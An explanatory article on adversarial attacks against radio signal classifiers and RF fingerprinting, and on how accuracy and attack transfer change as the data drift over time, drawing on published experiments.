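# Adversarial robustness of signal classifiers when the data distribution changes over time

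## What is a signal classifier, how is it attacked, and what does it mean for its data to change?

A signal classifier is a model that assigns a label to a received radio signal, such as its modulation type or the identity of its transmitter. Like other classifiers built on neural networks, it can fail when someone adds a small, computed disturbance to its input. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct under such a disturbance. Researchers usually measure robustness on signals recorded under the same conditions as the training data, but a deployed classifier may run for months or years while transmitters age, traffic shifts and the paths between antennas change.

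### Signals, labels and two tasks

A receiver turns a radio wave into a series of number pairs called I/Q samples. The in-phase number (I) measures the part of the wave in step with a reference oscillation at the carrier frequency, and the quadrature number (Q) measures the part a quarter of a cycle out of step. Together they fix the wave's amplitude and phase at each instant. Many classifiers take these pairs directly as input. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) tests its attacks on RML2016.10a, a synthetic public data set in which each example consists of 128 I values and 128 Q values. Each signal is therefore a point in a 256-dimensional space.

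Modulation classification means recognising how a signal encodes its data. BPSK, a simple scheme, carries one bit at a time by switching between two opposite phases. 16-QAM carries four bits at a time using sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. Plotted as I against Q, a clean BPSK signal forms two clusters of points and a clean 16-QAM signal forms sixteen, but noise and echoes blur the clusters together, which makes the task hard. National spectrum-monitoring services use modulation recognition to identify the kind of device behind an unknown emission. *Technical identification of digital signals* (2017), a recommendation from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists software that estimates the modulation from I/Q recordings among its tools. In many cases an operator still has to step in, and the recommendation doesn't require the software to be a trained model.

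RF fingerprinting identifies a transmitter from the small distortions its hardware leaves in the signal, which vary between devices because no two oscillators, mixers or amplifiers are exactly alike. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the method on LoRa, a low-power radio protocol for small connected devices. Every LoRa packet opens with the same preamble, so once the receiver has removed the effects of the channel (the path between transmitter and receiver), any remaining differences between two devices' preambles come mostly from their hardware.

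The best-known commercial use is at sea. Ships broadcast their identity through a beacon called AIS, which a crew can switch off. The French company Unseenlabs identifies and tracks ships that have done so from the emissions of their other electronics. It had 17 satellites in November 2025, according to Sensors and Systems' *New Satellites Launching to Enhance Maritime Visibility* (2025). The company considers a ship's radio "fingerprint" much harder to fake or turn off than AIS, according to World Ports' *Satellite RF Tracking Follows the Dark Ships that AIS Can't See*. Tarre's *Unseenlabs launches second-gen satellites for wider RF* (2026) reported that the company's first-generation satellites were still doing maritime work in July 2026. HawkEye 360, another satellite company, uses AI to assign ships identifiers that persist from one satellite collection to the next. In its announcement,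 ASDNews' *HawkEye 360 Launches Vessel Custody ID to Strengthen National Security* (2025), the company did not disclose whether hardware distortions play any part.

### Computing an attack

Training a classifier means choosing its parameters $\theta$ so that a loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$ is small on average over the training data. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ of a signal $x$ a low probability. An attacker at the receiving end cannot change $\theta$ and changes the input instead. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, describe this as training in reverse: the same loss, now maximised over the input. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is an approximate solution of

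$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint limits the perturbation's size to $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget. With $p=\infty$, the budget caps the change to each value. With $p=2$, it caps the perturbation's total energy, which radio researchers tend to prefer because a stronger perturbation takes more power to transmit. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, a review by Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a perturbation that makes a classifier label a QPSK signal (four phases, two bits at a time) as 16-QAM.

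The cheapest way to approximate the maximum is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, and moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

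They argue that such a crude step works because neural networks behave almost linearly. Take a linear score with $n$ inputs, each with a weight of size $m$. Pushing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a signal of 256 values, the crafted perturbation therefore moves the score 16 times as far as noise does, and noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 decibels more, to match it. Real classifiers are not linear, so this factor is only a guide, but it explains why an attack can succeed at power levels where ordinary jamming has hardly any effect.

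Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $t$ counts steps. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step overshoots it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this procedure from up to 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From these experiments they conjectured, without proving it, that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. The method became a standard benchmark. In Ma and colleagues' LoRa experiments, it caused a convolutional network to misclassify 96.2% of packets, compared with 87.2% for the single-step method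 at the same strength.

Both methods compute a separate perturbation for each signal, so the attacker must know the signal before it reaches the classifier. That is rarely possible on a live radio link. A universal perturbation avoids the difficulty: it is one fixed vector $v$ that works on most inputs. Following Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, with $f(x)$ for the label the classifier gives to $x$, it must satisfy

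$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big] \ge r,$$

where $\xi$ is the budget and $r$ the share of inputs whose label should change. Their algorithm goes through a sample of inputs. Whenever the current $v$ fails on one of them, it adds the smallest push that carries that input across the classifier's decision boundary, then shrinks $v$ back to the budget if necessary. Sadeghi and Larsson found a faster route for radio. They computed the loss gradient for each of a set of signals (50 in their timing runs), took the direction that those gradients most have in common (their first principal component), and scaled it to the power allowed. The result roughly halved the accuracy of a modulation classifier with a tenth of the signal's power, and it worked nearly as well when shifted in time, so the attacker need not synchronise with the transmitter.

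The probability in this definition is over inputs drawn from $\mu$, the distribution of the data on which the attacker computed $v$, so the definition gives no guarantee for signals from any other distribution.

### What the attacker knows, and where the perturbation enters

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute the gradients above directly. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate model for the same task, uses it to compute the perturbation, and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to work on another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who builds the surrogate by sending chosen inputs to the target and recording the labels it returns. Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker normally can't do this because the classifier is inside someone else's receiver. The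 attacker has to record signals over their own channel and train the surrogate on those.

This second setting is usually called "black-box", but the term covers very different amounts of knowledge. Sadeghi and Larsson used a surrogate with a different architecture and found its universal perturbation about as effective as the white-box one. Flowers and colleagues note that Sadeghi and Larsson still assumed the attacker had the target's whole training set. Ma and colleagues separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data. In their hardest setting, the attacker has neither and must record signals from other devices of the same kind.

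A second distinction concerns the point of entry. Most experiments add $\delta$ to the numbers that go into the classifier, as if the attacker had already broken into the receiver. That gives a worst case. Over the air, the receiver picks up something closer to

$$r = h_s * s + h_a * \delta + n,$$

where $s$ is the legitimate signal, $n$ is noise, $h_s$ and $h_a$ describe the two channels, and $*$ is convolution, the operation that adds up delayed and weakened copies. The perturbation arrives altered by a channel that the attacker may not know. Flowers and colleagues divide such attacks by their origin. A transmitter can perturb its own signal to hide from an eavesdropper, in which case $h_a$ equals $h_s$ but the intended recipient must still be able to decode the message. Or a separate device can transmit the perturbation, and then the two signals are not synchronised.

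Researchers state the strength of an attack as the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_\delta}{P_x},$$

with $P_\delta$ the power of the perturbation and $P_x$ that of the signal. At −16 dB, a value Ma and colleagues use, the ratio is $10^{-1.6}\approx 0.025$, so the perturbation has about 2.5% of the signal's power and about 16% of its amplitude. If the signal is itself 10 dB stronger than the noise, the perturbation lies 6 dB below the noise, at a quarter of its power. Comparing such figures across papers takes some care. Flowers and colleagues report the ratio the other way up, signal over perturbation. Ma's team add the perturbation to a processed spectrogram (a map of the signal's frequencies over time) and not to the radio wave, so their 2.5% is a share of the spectrogram's power and does not translate directly into what an attacker would have to transmit.

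Studies also measure success differently. Robust accuracy is the share of test signals that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share misclassified because of the attack, but Ma and colleagues count every signal misclassified under attack, including those the classifier would have got wrong anyway. This makes little difference for a newly trained classifier with 97.6% accuracy. But if accuracy later fell to 70% for reasons unrelated to any attack, their formula would give a 30% success rate even with no perturbation.

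### How the data can change

Write $P_t(x,y)$ for the joint distribution of signals and labels at time $t$, that is, how likely each combination of received signal and correct label is at that time. Drift is any change in $P_t$, and data that drift are non-stationary. The distribution splits in two ways,

$$P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x\mid y),$$

and the factors correspond to different things that can happen to a receiver.

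The distribution of inputs, $P_t(x)$, can change. Suppose an operator moves a monitoring antenna from a rooftop to street level. More signals now arrive weak and blurred by echoes, although the transmissions themselves are the same. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the quantities that can alter a received signal without changing its modulation: the channel's response, the noise level, errors in timing, frequency and phase, and the Doppler shift from motion. Any of these can change between training and use.

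The class frequencies, $P_t(y)$, can change while the signals within each class look the same as before. A network upgrade might raise 16-QAM from a tenth of the traffic to half.

The relation between input and label, $P_t(y\mid x)$, can also change. Fingerprinting is more exposed to this than modulation classification, because it relies on device flaws, which can drift, whereas a standard defines 16-QAM. Suppose transmitter A runs 200 hertz above its nominal frequency and transmitter B runs 500 hertz above. As their oscillators age, A's offset rises to 500 hertz and B's to 800. A signal that is 500 hertz too high now comes from A, but a classifier using the old rule still attributes it to B.

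Real changes seldom affect only one factor. After the upgrade in the second example, a noisy signal that could be either QPSK or 16-QAM is more likely than before to be 16-QAM, so $P_t(y\mid x)$ changes too. Measurements are needed to determine how much accuracy classifiers lose to such changes.

Work on drift also uses the word "adversarial" for methods that involve no attack. In domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained under one set of conditions to another, a common technique trains two networks against each other. One is trained to identify which set of conditions a signal's features came from, and the other is trained to produce features that make this impossible. Generative adversarial networks similarly train one network to produce artificial signals and another to detect them, and Huang and colleagues describe their use for enlarging small training sets. In security, adversarial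 training means training a classifier on attacked examples so that it resists attacks. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial training" in both senses.

### Three dates in one

Mądry and colleagues define the quantity that a robust classifier should minimise as

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

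the average worst-case loss, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations allowed. There is a single distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in this formula and no time. Radio research took over the same assumption. Flowers and colleagues state it outright: the training data come from the distribution that the system will meet in operation. RML2016.10a builds it in, since half of one synthetic collection serves for training and the other half for testing. Owfi and colleagues concede that their own earlier defence rested on it and call it unrealistic for practical wireless systems.

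For a deployed classifier the assumption merges three dates: when the model was trained, when the attacker's data were recorded, and when the test signals arrive. Pulled apart, the success rate of a universal perturbation is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{t_{\text{test}}}}\big[f_{\theta(t_{\text{train}})}(x+v(t_{\text{attack}}))\neq y\big].$$

An ordinary test sets $t_{\text{train}}$, $t_{\text{attack}}$ and $t_{\text{test}}$ equal. Moving only $t_{\text{test}}$ forward gives a frozen attack, computed once on old data and used on new signals. Moving $t_{\text{attack}}$ forward as well gives a refreshed attack, in which the adversary keeps recording signals and recomputes the perturbation. Updating the classifier moves $t_{\text{train}}$, and a perturbation made for the old model then has to transfer to the new one. Ma and colleagues are among the few who kept track of these dates. They trained on packets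 from four days in August and September 2022, computed a universal perturbation from one day's recordings, and added it to packets that arrived between 28 December and 6 January.

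## How much accuracy do radio classifiers lose when conditions change but nobody attacks?

Measuring an attack's effect after conditions change requires knowing the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions without the attack. Researchers have measured this mainly for RF fingerprinting. Their results range from almost no loss to the loss of nearly all accuracy, and much of that variation comes from how they recorded the data.

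### One day for training, another for testing

The worst figures come from Agadakos, Agadakos and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild*. They trained networks to identify Wi-Fi transmitters from 64 microseconds of signal. When training and test data came from the same day, their recurrent network, which reads the signal as a sequence, picked the right device out of 100 for 70% of the test signals. When tested on data from a different day, it was right 10% of the time with one day of training data and 21% with two. An ordinary convolutional network scored 3% on the cross-day test with one day of training data, close to the 2% expected from guessing among the 50 devices in that test.

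The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of time. The same-day network had 800 training signals per device, while the cross-day networks had 100 and 218. The rise from 10% to 21% may therefore be due as much to the extra signals as to the second day. The day numbers also don't match calendar dates, so "day 1" could be the first day of the 13-day span for one device and the second for another.

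Later recordings were better suited to finding out why accuracy falls. In *Comprehensive RF Dataset Collection and Release*, Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui (2022) recorded 25 LoRa devices indoors, outdoors and through a cable on each of five consecutive days. A cable avoids echoes and interference from people moving nearby, so if accuracy also falls between days on the cable, the wireless channel can't be the only cause. The paper reports no accuracies.

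In *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) connected six software-defined radios (radios that do most of their signal processing in reprogrammable parts) by cable, one at a time, to a seventh that acted as receiver. Over three days they recorded 13 rounds, switching the transmitter and receiver off and on after every recording. A network trained on the raw I/Q samples of some rounds identified the transmitters in another round with an average accuracy of 30% to 60%, compared with 17% for guessing. Training on more rounds didn't help. When they instead let each transmitter run for three days without a restart, and trained and tested on different portions of those recordings, accuracy rose to about 99%, even for portions recorded days apart.

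They conclude that restarting the radios is the main cause of the day-to-day loss in accuracy, and that changes in the wireless channel add to it. They suspect that the radios' software sets some internal parameters a little differently at each start.

The cable experiment rules out the channel as the sole cause. The evidence that the restart is a cause is good but has gaps. Because the transmitter and receiver restarted together, the data don't show which of the two changed. In the uninterrupted recordings, each device appears only in its own three-day session, so a network could score just as well by recognising any feature of the session instead of the device. All seven radios were also the same model. Two of the three researchers have since studied the question further. Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025), in *Shifting Signatures*, found that reloading a radio's firmware also changes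 its fingerprint, and Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026), in *Beyond Static Signatures*, analysed the changes that follow when a radio's reprogrammable chip reloads its configuration. This work also used software-defined radios, so it is still unknown whether the cheaper, fixed-purpose chips in phones and sensors behave the same way.

AlHazbi and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to replace the raw samples with pictures. Each picture shows how many of 100,000 samples fell on each spot of the I-Q plane, which averages out much of the noise. On the cable, five training rounds gave more than 90% accuracy with the pictures, compared with about 35% with raw samples. Over the air, across four days with restarts, accuracy with the pictures was about 85%.

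### Recordings that span weeks and months

In longer recordings, accuracy usually drops as soon as the test signals come from outside the training session, then hardly declines further. This suggests that ageing hardware doesn't cause most of the loss, because ageing would lower accuracy a little more every week.

For *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues recorded 5.17 million messages from all 66 operational Iridium satellites on 32 consecutive days in the summer of 2025. They trained a classifier on the first seven days and did not update it afterwards. With a preprocessing step that evens out each signal's amplitude, frequency and phase, the classifier averaged 97.75% accuracy over the remaining 25 days, and its best and worst days were 0.41 percentage points apart. Without that step, it averaged 90.81%. A third version, which added artificial variation to the training data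 and a domain-adaptation objective, averaged 95.12%, worse than preprocessing alone. The accuracy of all three versions changed visibly at the end of the training week and then stayed nearly level.

Results for ships are similar. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tests a detector that tells enrolled ships from unknown ones by their AIS transmissions. It measures performance by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The detector scored 0.986 with a random split of one session, 0.962 with at least half an hour between training and test signals, 0.935 at about five days, and 0.956 at ten days or more. Each test used a different set of ships, and only nine qualified for the five-day test, so its lower score may not be meaningful. For Orbcomm satellites, *OrbID* (2025) reports that performance did not deteriorate over roughly two months, except that results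 were especially good when both signals came from the same day.

The simplest explanation is that randomly splitting a single session into training and test data overstates the classifier's accuracy. In the Wi-Fi recordings of *WiSig* (2021), same-day accuracy exceeded 99%, but the training and test signals came from the same half-second capture. Accuracy fell on signals recorded a few weeks later, and training on more days reduced the loss. Satellites may also be an easy case, because they seldom restart and the Iridium receiver stayed on one roof throughout.

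These results reveal little about accuracy over a whole year. Guo and colleagues note that one month of data can't show seasonal drift. Ma and colleagues' LoRa classifier stayed above 92% accuracy for months. Among the newer recordings, the longest gap is in *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026), which covers 31 devices, with about a year between some of the sets. Albousayri and Hamdaoui don't report accuracy across that year. Computing it will require discarding the first minutes of some recordings, when the devices were still warming up.

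### What changes, and how fast

Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, a survey, write the signal that reaches the classifier as

$$y = \mathcal{R}\big(h * \mathcal{F}_k(x)\big) + n .$$

Here $x$ is the ideal waveform of the message, $\mathcal{F}_k$ the distortion added by the hardware of transmitter $k$, $h$ the channel, $\mathcal{R}$ the distortion added by the receiver, and $n$ noise. Only $\mathcal{F}_k$ identifies the device, and the classifier's input always combines it with the other terms. The survey describes these hardware flaws as unique and stable, but the restart experiments suggest that they are not completely stable.

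The channel $h$ changes fastest. When a person walked past the wireless link of AlHazbi and colleagues, the received samples changed drastically, then recovered within seconds. Moving a device changes its channel for as long as the device stays in the new place. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's outdoor recordings, a network trained on raw I/Q samples from devices 1 metre away was 99.7% accurate at that distance, 82.8% at 1.5 metres, 96.4% at 2 metres and 77.9% at 3 metres. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because accuracy was lower at 1.5 metres than at 2.

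Temperature changes can reduce accuracy within minutes. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, switched on 12 cold Bluetooth devices and recorded them for 20 minutes. The chips warmed from about 30 °C to 56 °C in the first five minutes. A network trained on the first three minutes, when the chips reached 52 °C, fell to about 40% accuracy on later signals, although no device had moved and the chips had warmed only about 4 °C more. Accuracy fell mainly because a transmitter's frequency offset, one of the strongest features in a fingerprint, changes with temperature. Removing the offset before classification kept accuracy at about 90%. Giving the network the chip's temperature as an extra input kept it above 97%, but this requires every device to measure and transmit its temperature.

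A restart changes the fingerprint at once, and the new version seems to last until the next restart. Changing the receiver has an equally abrupt effect. Albousayri, Hamdaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Bluetooth Fingerprint Identification Under Domain Shift Through Transient Phase Derivative*, trained on recordings from one receiver and tested on another, with both connected by cable. The accuracy of two older methods fell from 98% to 81% and from 95% to 88%, while their own stayed at about 99%. Changing both the receiver and the day reduces accuracy more. On receivers absent from training, the best method in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) reached 68%, 70% and 65% on the second, third and fourth days, again with no steady decline. With five receivers in the training data, its average over those days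 was 79%.

The message $x$ can change with every packet. Ageing is probably the slowest process and the hardest to isolate, since the other causes also vary over a long recording. *BladeSEI* (2026) helps with this by providing a data set of 12 radar-like emitters, recorded in a chamber without echoes and again in exactly the same way the next day. It also includes recordings of heated emitters. Because the channel is held constant, any difference between the two days has to come from the hardware.

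Modulation classifiers share the problems of channel and receiver. Restarts and warm-up should matter less to them than to fingerprinting.

### Learning the room or the message

A network can learn any feature that predicts the label in its training data. Suppose sensor A always stands by the window and sensor B in the corridor. The echoes in each place then identify the sensor as well as its hardware does, and are often easier to learn because they distort the signal far more than a slightly faulty mixer does. A network that learns the echoes instead of the hardware is very accurate while the sensors stay in place, but its accuracy drops when someone swaps them.

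Guo and colleagues trained detectors to tell genuine Iridium signals from imitations they transmitted themselves, first in an office with a clear line of sight. The detectors were almost perfect there. In places they hadn't been trained on, some had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the imitations as more genuine than the real signals. The imitating transmitter, the receiver and the software were the same throughout, so the detectors must have relied largely on signs of the propagation path, such as signal strength and echoes. Training on imitations from three places fixed the problem, but preprocessing didn't.

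A network can come to rely on the message in the same way. Bluetooth devices hop between frequencies, and a header field and a checksum in each packet change with the frequency. When Albousayri and colleagues trained on one frequency and tested on another, the accuracy of a network given the whole packet fell below 10%. A network given only the opening of the packet, which is identical every time, did better, so the changed content explains at least part of the drop. The first network had learned how each device distorts one particular sequence of bits. A network can also simply read the sender's address. To prevent this, Albousayri and Hamdaoui gave all 31 devices in their 2026 data set the same address. Agadakos and colleagues trained on random fragments of each signal, so that no identifier appeared in a predictable position. Their recurrent network lost only a few points of accuracy on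 the 100 Wi-Fi devices, but their two convolutional networks lost more than half of their accuracy.

Some channel effects can be removed with arithmetic. The path from transmitter to receiver turns the signal's phase by an angle $\theta$ that depends on the path's length. At Bluetooth's 2.4 gigahertz, 12.5 centimetres of extra distance make a full turn, so moving a device by a hand's breadth scrambles the raw I/Q values. Albousayri and colleagues give the network the rate at which the phase changes. If $\phi(t)$ is the phase that carries the message and $f_{\text{off}}$ the transmitter's frequency offset, then

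$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[\phi(t) + 2\pi f_{\text{off}}\,t + \theta\big] = \frac{d\phi}{dt} + 2\pi f_{\text{off}},$$

and the constant $\theta$ disappears. At 3 metres, where raw samples gave 77.9%, this method gave 90.7%. But $f_{\text{off}}$ is still there, and that is the quantity that moves with temperature. Removing it as well would discard part of what distinguishes one device from another.

### A stale model or harder signals?

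A single accuracy on later data leaves out most of what one would like to know. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, a study of images and text, arrange the results in a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into consecutive periods and train one model $f_i$ on everything up to and including period $i$. The entry

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{perf}(f_i, \mathcal{D}_j)$$

is that model's performance on the data $\mathcal{D}_j$ of period $j$. If the model's training covered period $j$, they test it only on examples held back from training.

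Here is an invented example for a fingerprint classifier, with accuracies in per cent:

| Trained up to | Tested on January | Tested on February | Tested on March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 96 | 84 | 60 |
| February | 95 | 92 | 66 |
| March | 95 | 91 | 75 |

In the top row, the accuracy of a model that is never updated falls from 96% to 60%. That row alone doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the model's age. The bottom right entry shows that even a model trained on March's signals gets only 75% of them right, perhaps because a new metal wall has weakened every transmission. Harder signals therefore account for 21 of the 36 points lost, and the model's age accounts for the other 15. If the bottom right entry were 95%, the model's age would account for nearly the whole loss, and retraining would recover it.

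Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this comparison into a ratio. With $A(t,\tau)$ for the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained on data from time $t$, they compute

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

capped at 1. In the example, January's model keeps $60/75 = 80\%$ of the accuracy attainable in March. (Their models learn from one period only, while those in the matrix learn from all periods so far, but the idea carries over.) Their own illustration uses images, portraits from American school yearbooks that a model sorts by sex. Around 1970, accuracy was about 99% on portraits from the training period and 77% on later ones. Averaged over the later years, however, the old model still reached about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on those years, so much of the drop came from portraits that had become harder to sort.

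If the later period has only a few labelled signals for training, the new model will perform poorly. This distorts the ratio's denominator and makes the old model seem less outdated than it is. Calculating the ratio also requires labelled data from the test period, which the operator of a deployed classifier often lacks.

Radio studies rarely report how accurate a model trained under the new conditions would be, but some contain a substitute. In the temperature experiment, the network that received the chip temperature had trained on the same three minutes as the one that fell to 40%, yet it still identified more than 97% of the later signals. The later signals were therefore no harder to tell apart, and the other network lost accuracy because it was out of date. The restart experiment supports the same explanation, since pictures made from the same recordings brought accuracy back above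 90%. There is no such check for the 10% that Agadakos and colleagues measured in 2019. They didn't report a network trained and tested on the second day with equally few signals, so nobody can say how much of that loss a newer model would have avoided.

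## Does an attack computed on old recordings still work months later?

In the only radio experiment that has tested this directly, the attack still worked. Ma and colleagues computed a universal perturbation from LoRa packets recorded in August 2022, and it was about as effective on packets from four months later. But the classifier itself lost little accuracy over those months, so the experiment shows only that a fixed attack can still work after mild drift. The effect of stronger drift depends on why perturbations transfer.

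### Why perturbations transfer

The simplest case is a pair of linear classifiers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two that were trained on different subsets of the same images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They learned similar weights, so a perturbation that works against one also works against the other.

For deep networks, the explanation is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to perturbations aligning with a model's weights, but *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that this explanation did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Later work looked at gradients instead. According to Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, an attack transfers well when the loss of both models rises in the same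 direction around an input.

Other researchers attribute the transfer of attacks between models to the data. Ilyas and colleagues, as summarised in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), argue that data sets contain features that predict the label but stop predicting it after small changes to the input, and that any network trained on such data tends to learn them. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest that a perturbation transfers when it pushes an input outside the models' training distribution, where none of them has learned to classify inputs.

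These accounts differ, but they all suggest that attacks should transfer better between models trained on similar data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depends heavily on the particular pair of models, including whether they share training data. Drift matters because it can make the attacker's old data differ from the target's new data.

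### If only the signals change

Suppose a classifier tells transmitter A from transmitter B with a linear score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, and answers "A" when the score is positive. An attacker wants A's packets labelled as B and adds a fixed perturbation $v$ of length $\xi$. The score changes by

$$s(x+v) - s(x) = w\cdot v = -\xi\,\|w\|\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $v$ and the most damaging direction, $-w$. The signal $x$ has dropped out. As long as the operator leaves the classifier alone, the perturbation pushes a December packet exactly as hard as an August one.

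Drift changes how far the push has to carry a packet. If $m(x) = s(x)/\|w\|$ is the distance of one of A's packets from the decision boundary, with negative values for packets already on the wrong side, the share of A's packets labelled as B at time $t$ is

$$\Pr_{x\sim P_t(x\mid A)}\big[m(x) < \xi\cos\varphi\big].$$

When drift lowers a classifier's accuracy, it usually does so by moving signals towards or across the decision boundary, which in this model makes a frozen attack more successful. In extreme cases, drift alone causes the misclassification an attacker wants. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a network that was trained to identify four software-defined radios and tested two hours later with the radios in other places. Without any attack, the network labelled up to 98.71% of device 4's signals as device 3.

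In a deep network, the most damaging direction varies from one signal to the next. The attacker chose $v$ to suit the August signals. If drift moves the signals to a region where the network's gradient points in a different direction, $\varphi$ grows and the push weakens. The two effects oppose each other, and the theory doesn't determine which is larger when drift is strong.

### If the operator retrains the classifier

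If the operator retrains on recent signals while the attacker keeps the old surrogate and perturbation, the new weights $w'$ may point in a different direction from $w$. To restore the perturbation's full effect, the attacker has to raise its power by $-20\log_{10}\cos\varphi$ decibels, where $\varphi$ is now the angle between the perturbation and $-w'$. At 60°, the increase is 6 dB. If the new weights are unrelated to the old ones, the perturbation does no better than random noise.

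How far the weights turn depends on the kind of drift. If the signals of A and B scatter around their means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ with the same Gaussian spread $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

so only the difference between the means counts. Take the two ageing oscillators again, with A's frequency offset rising from 200 to 500 hertz and B's from 500 to 800. If both devices transmit equally often, retraining moves the threshold from 350 to 650 hertz. A perturbation that makes A's offset look 200 hertz higher fools the old classifier (400 is above 350) and the retrained one too (700 is above 650). Retraining has restored the accuracy on clean signals and done nothing about the attack. But if a restart had swapped the two offsets, the weights would have reversed, and the same perturbation would push A's packets further into their own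 class.

The experiments on retraining come from image recognition. Ding and colleagues note that retraining on the same data, from a new random start or in a new order, tends to produce models with the same weaknesses. They also cite a method designed to make the members of an ensemble differ. In a five-model ensemble trained this way, 79% of attacks still transferred between members. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that perturbations computed at one stage of a model's training remain partly effective at later stages.

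Larger changes to the model weaken old attacks more. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes, a tool that perturbs people's photos before they post them so that face recognition models trained on those photos fail. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a model released in March 2021. People's faces had hardly changed between those dates, so the failure was due to the new model rather than to drift. The comparison with radio is loose because Fawkes changes the photos a model is trained on, not the photos it is later tested on.

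Switching to adversarial training also blocks many old attacks, but retraining the same way later may not. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), also on images, attacks transferred poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers but much better among adversarially trained ones. An attacker's old surrogate may therefore stop working after the switch, but attacks computed on one adversarially trained version could still work on later ones.

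### Four months of LoRa packets

Ma and colleagues recorded ten LoRa devices, five boards each of two makes, in an office over five months. The devices stood still, two metres from the receiver, a software-defined radio, with nothing in between. The researchers trained three kinds of network, a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU), on 36,000 packets per device from 28 August and 2, 7 and 15 September 2022.

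They then computed universal perturbations using the packets from 28 August. The attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target and was trained on data from the same days, so this was close to a white-box attack. They added the perturbations to other packets from 28 August, and to packets from 28 and 30 December and 1, 3 and 6 January. They did not update any classifier in between.

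A perturbation at −16 dB succeeded against the CNN on 83.8% of the August packets. On the five later days the rate fluctuated around that level, with no clear decline. The recurrent networks showed the same pattern at far lower power, −39 to −37 dB for the LSTM and −32 to −30 dB for the GRU. The weakest perturbation used on the LSTM had about 1/200 the power of the weakest used on the CNN. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to retrain the surrogate or refresh the perturbation often.

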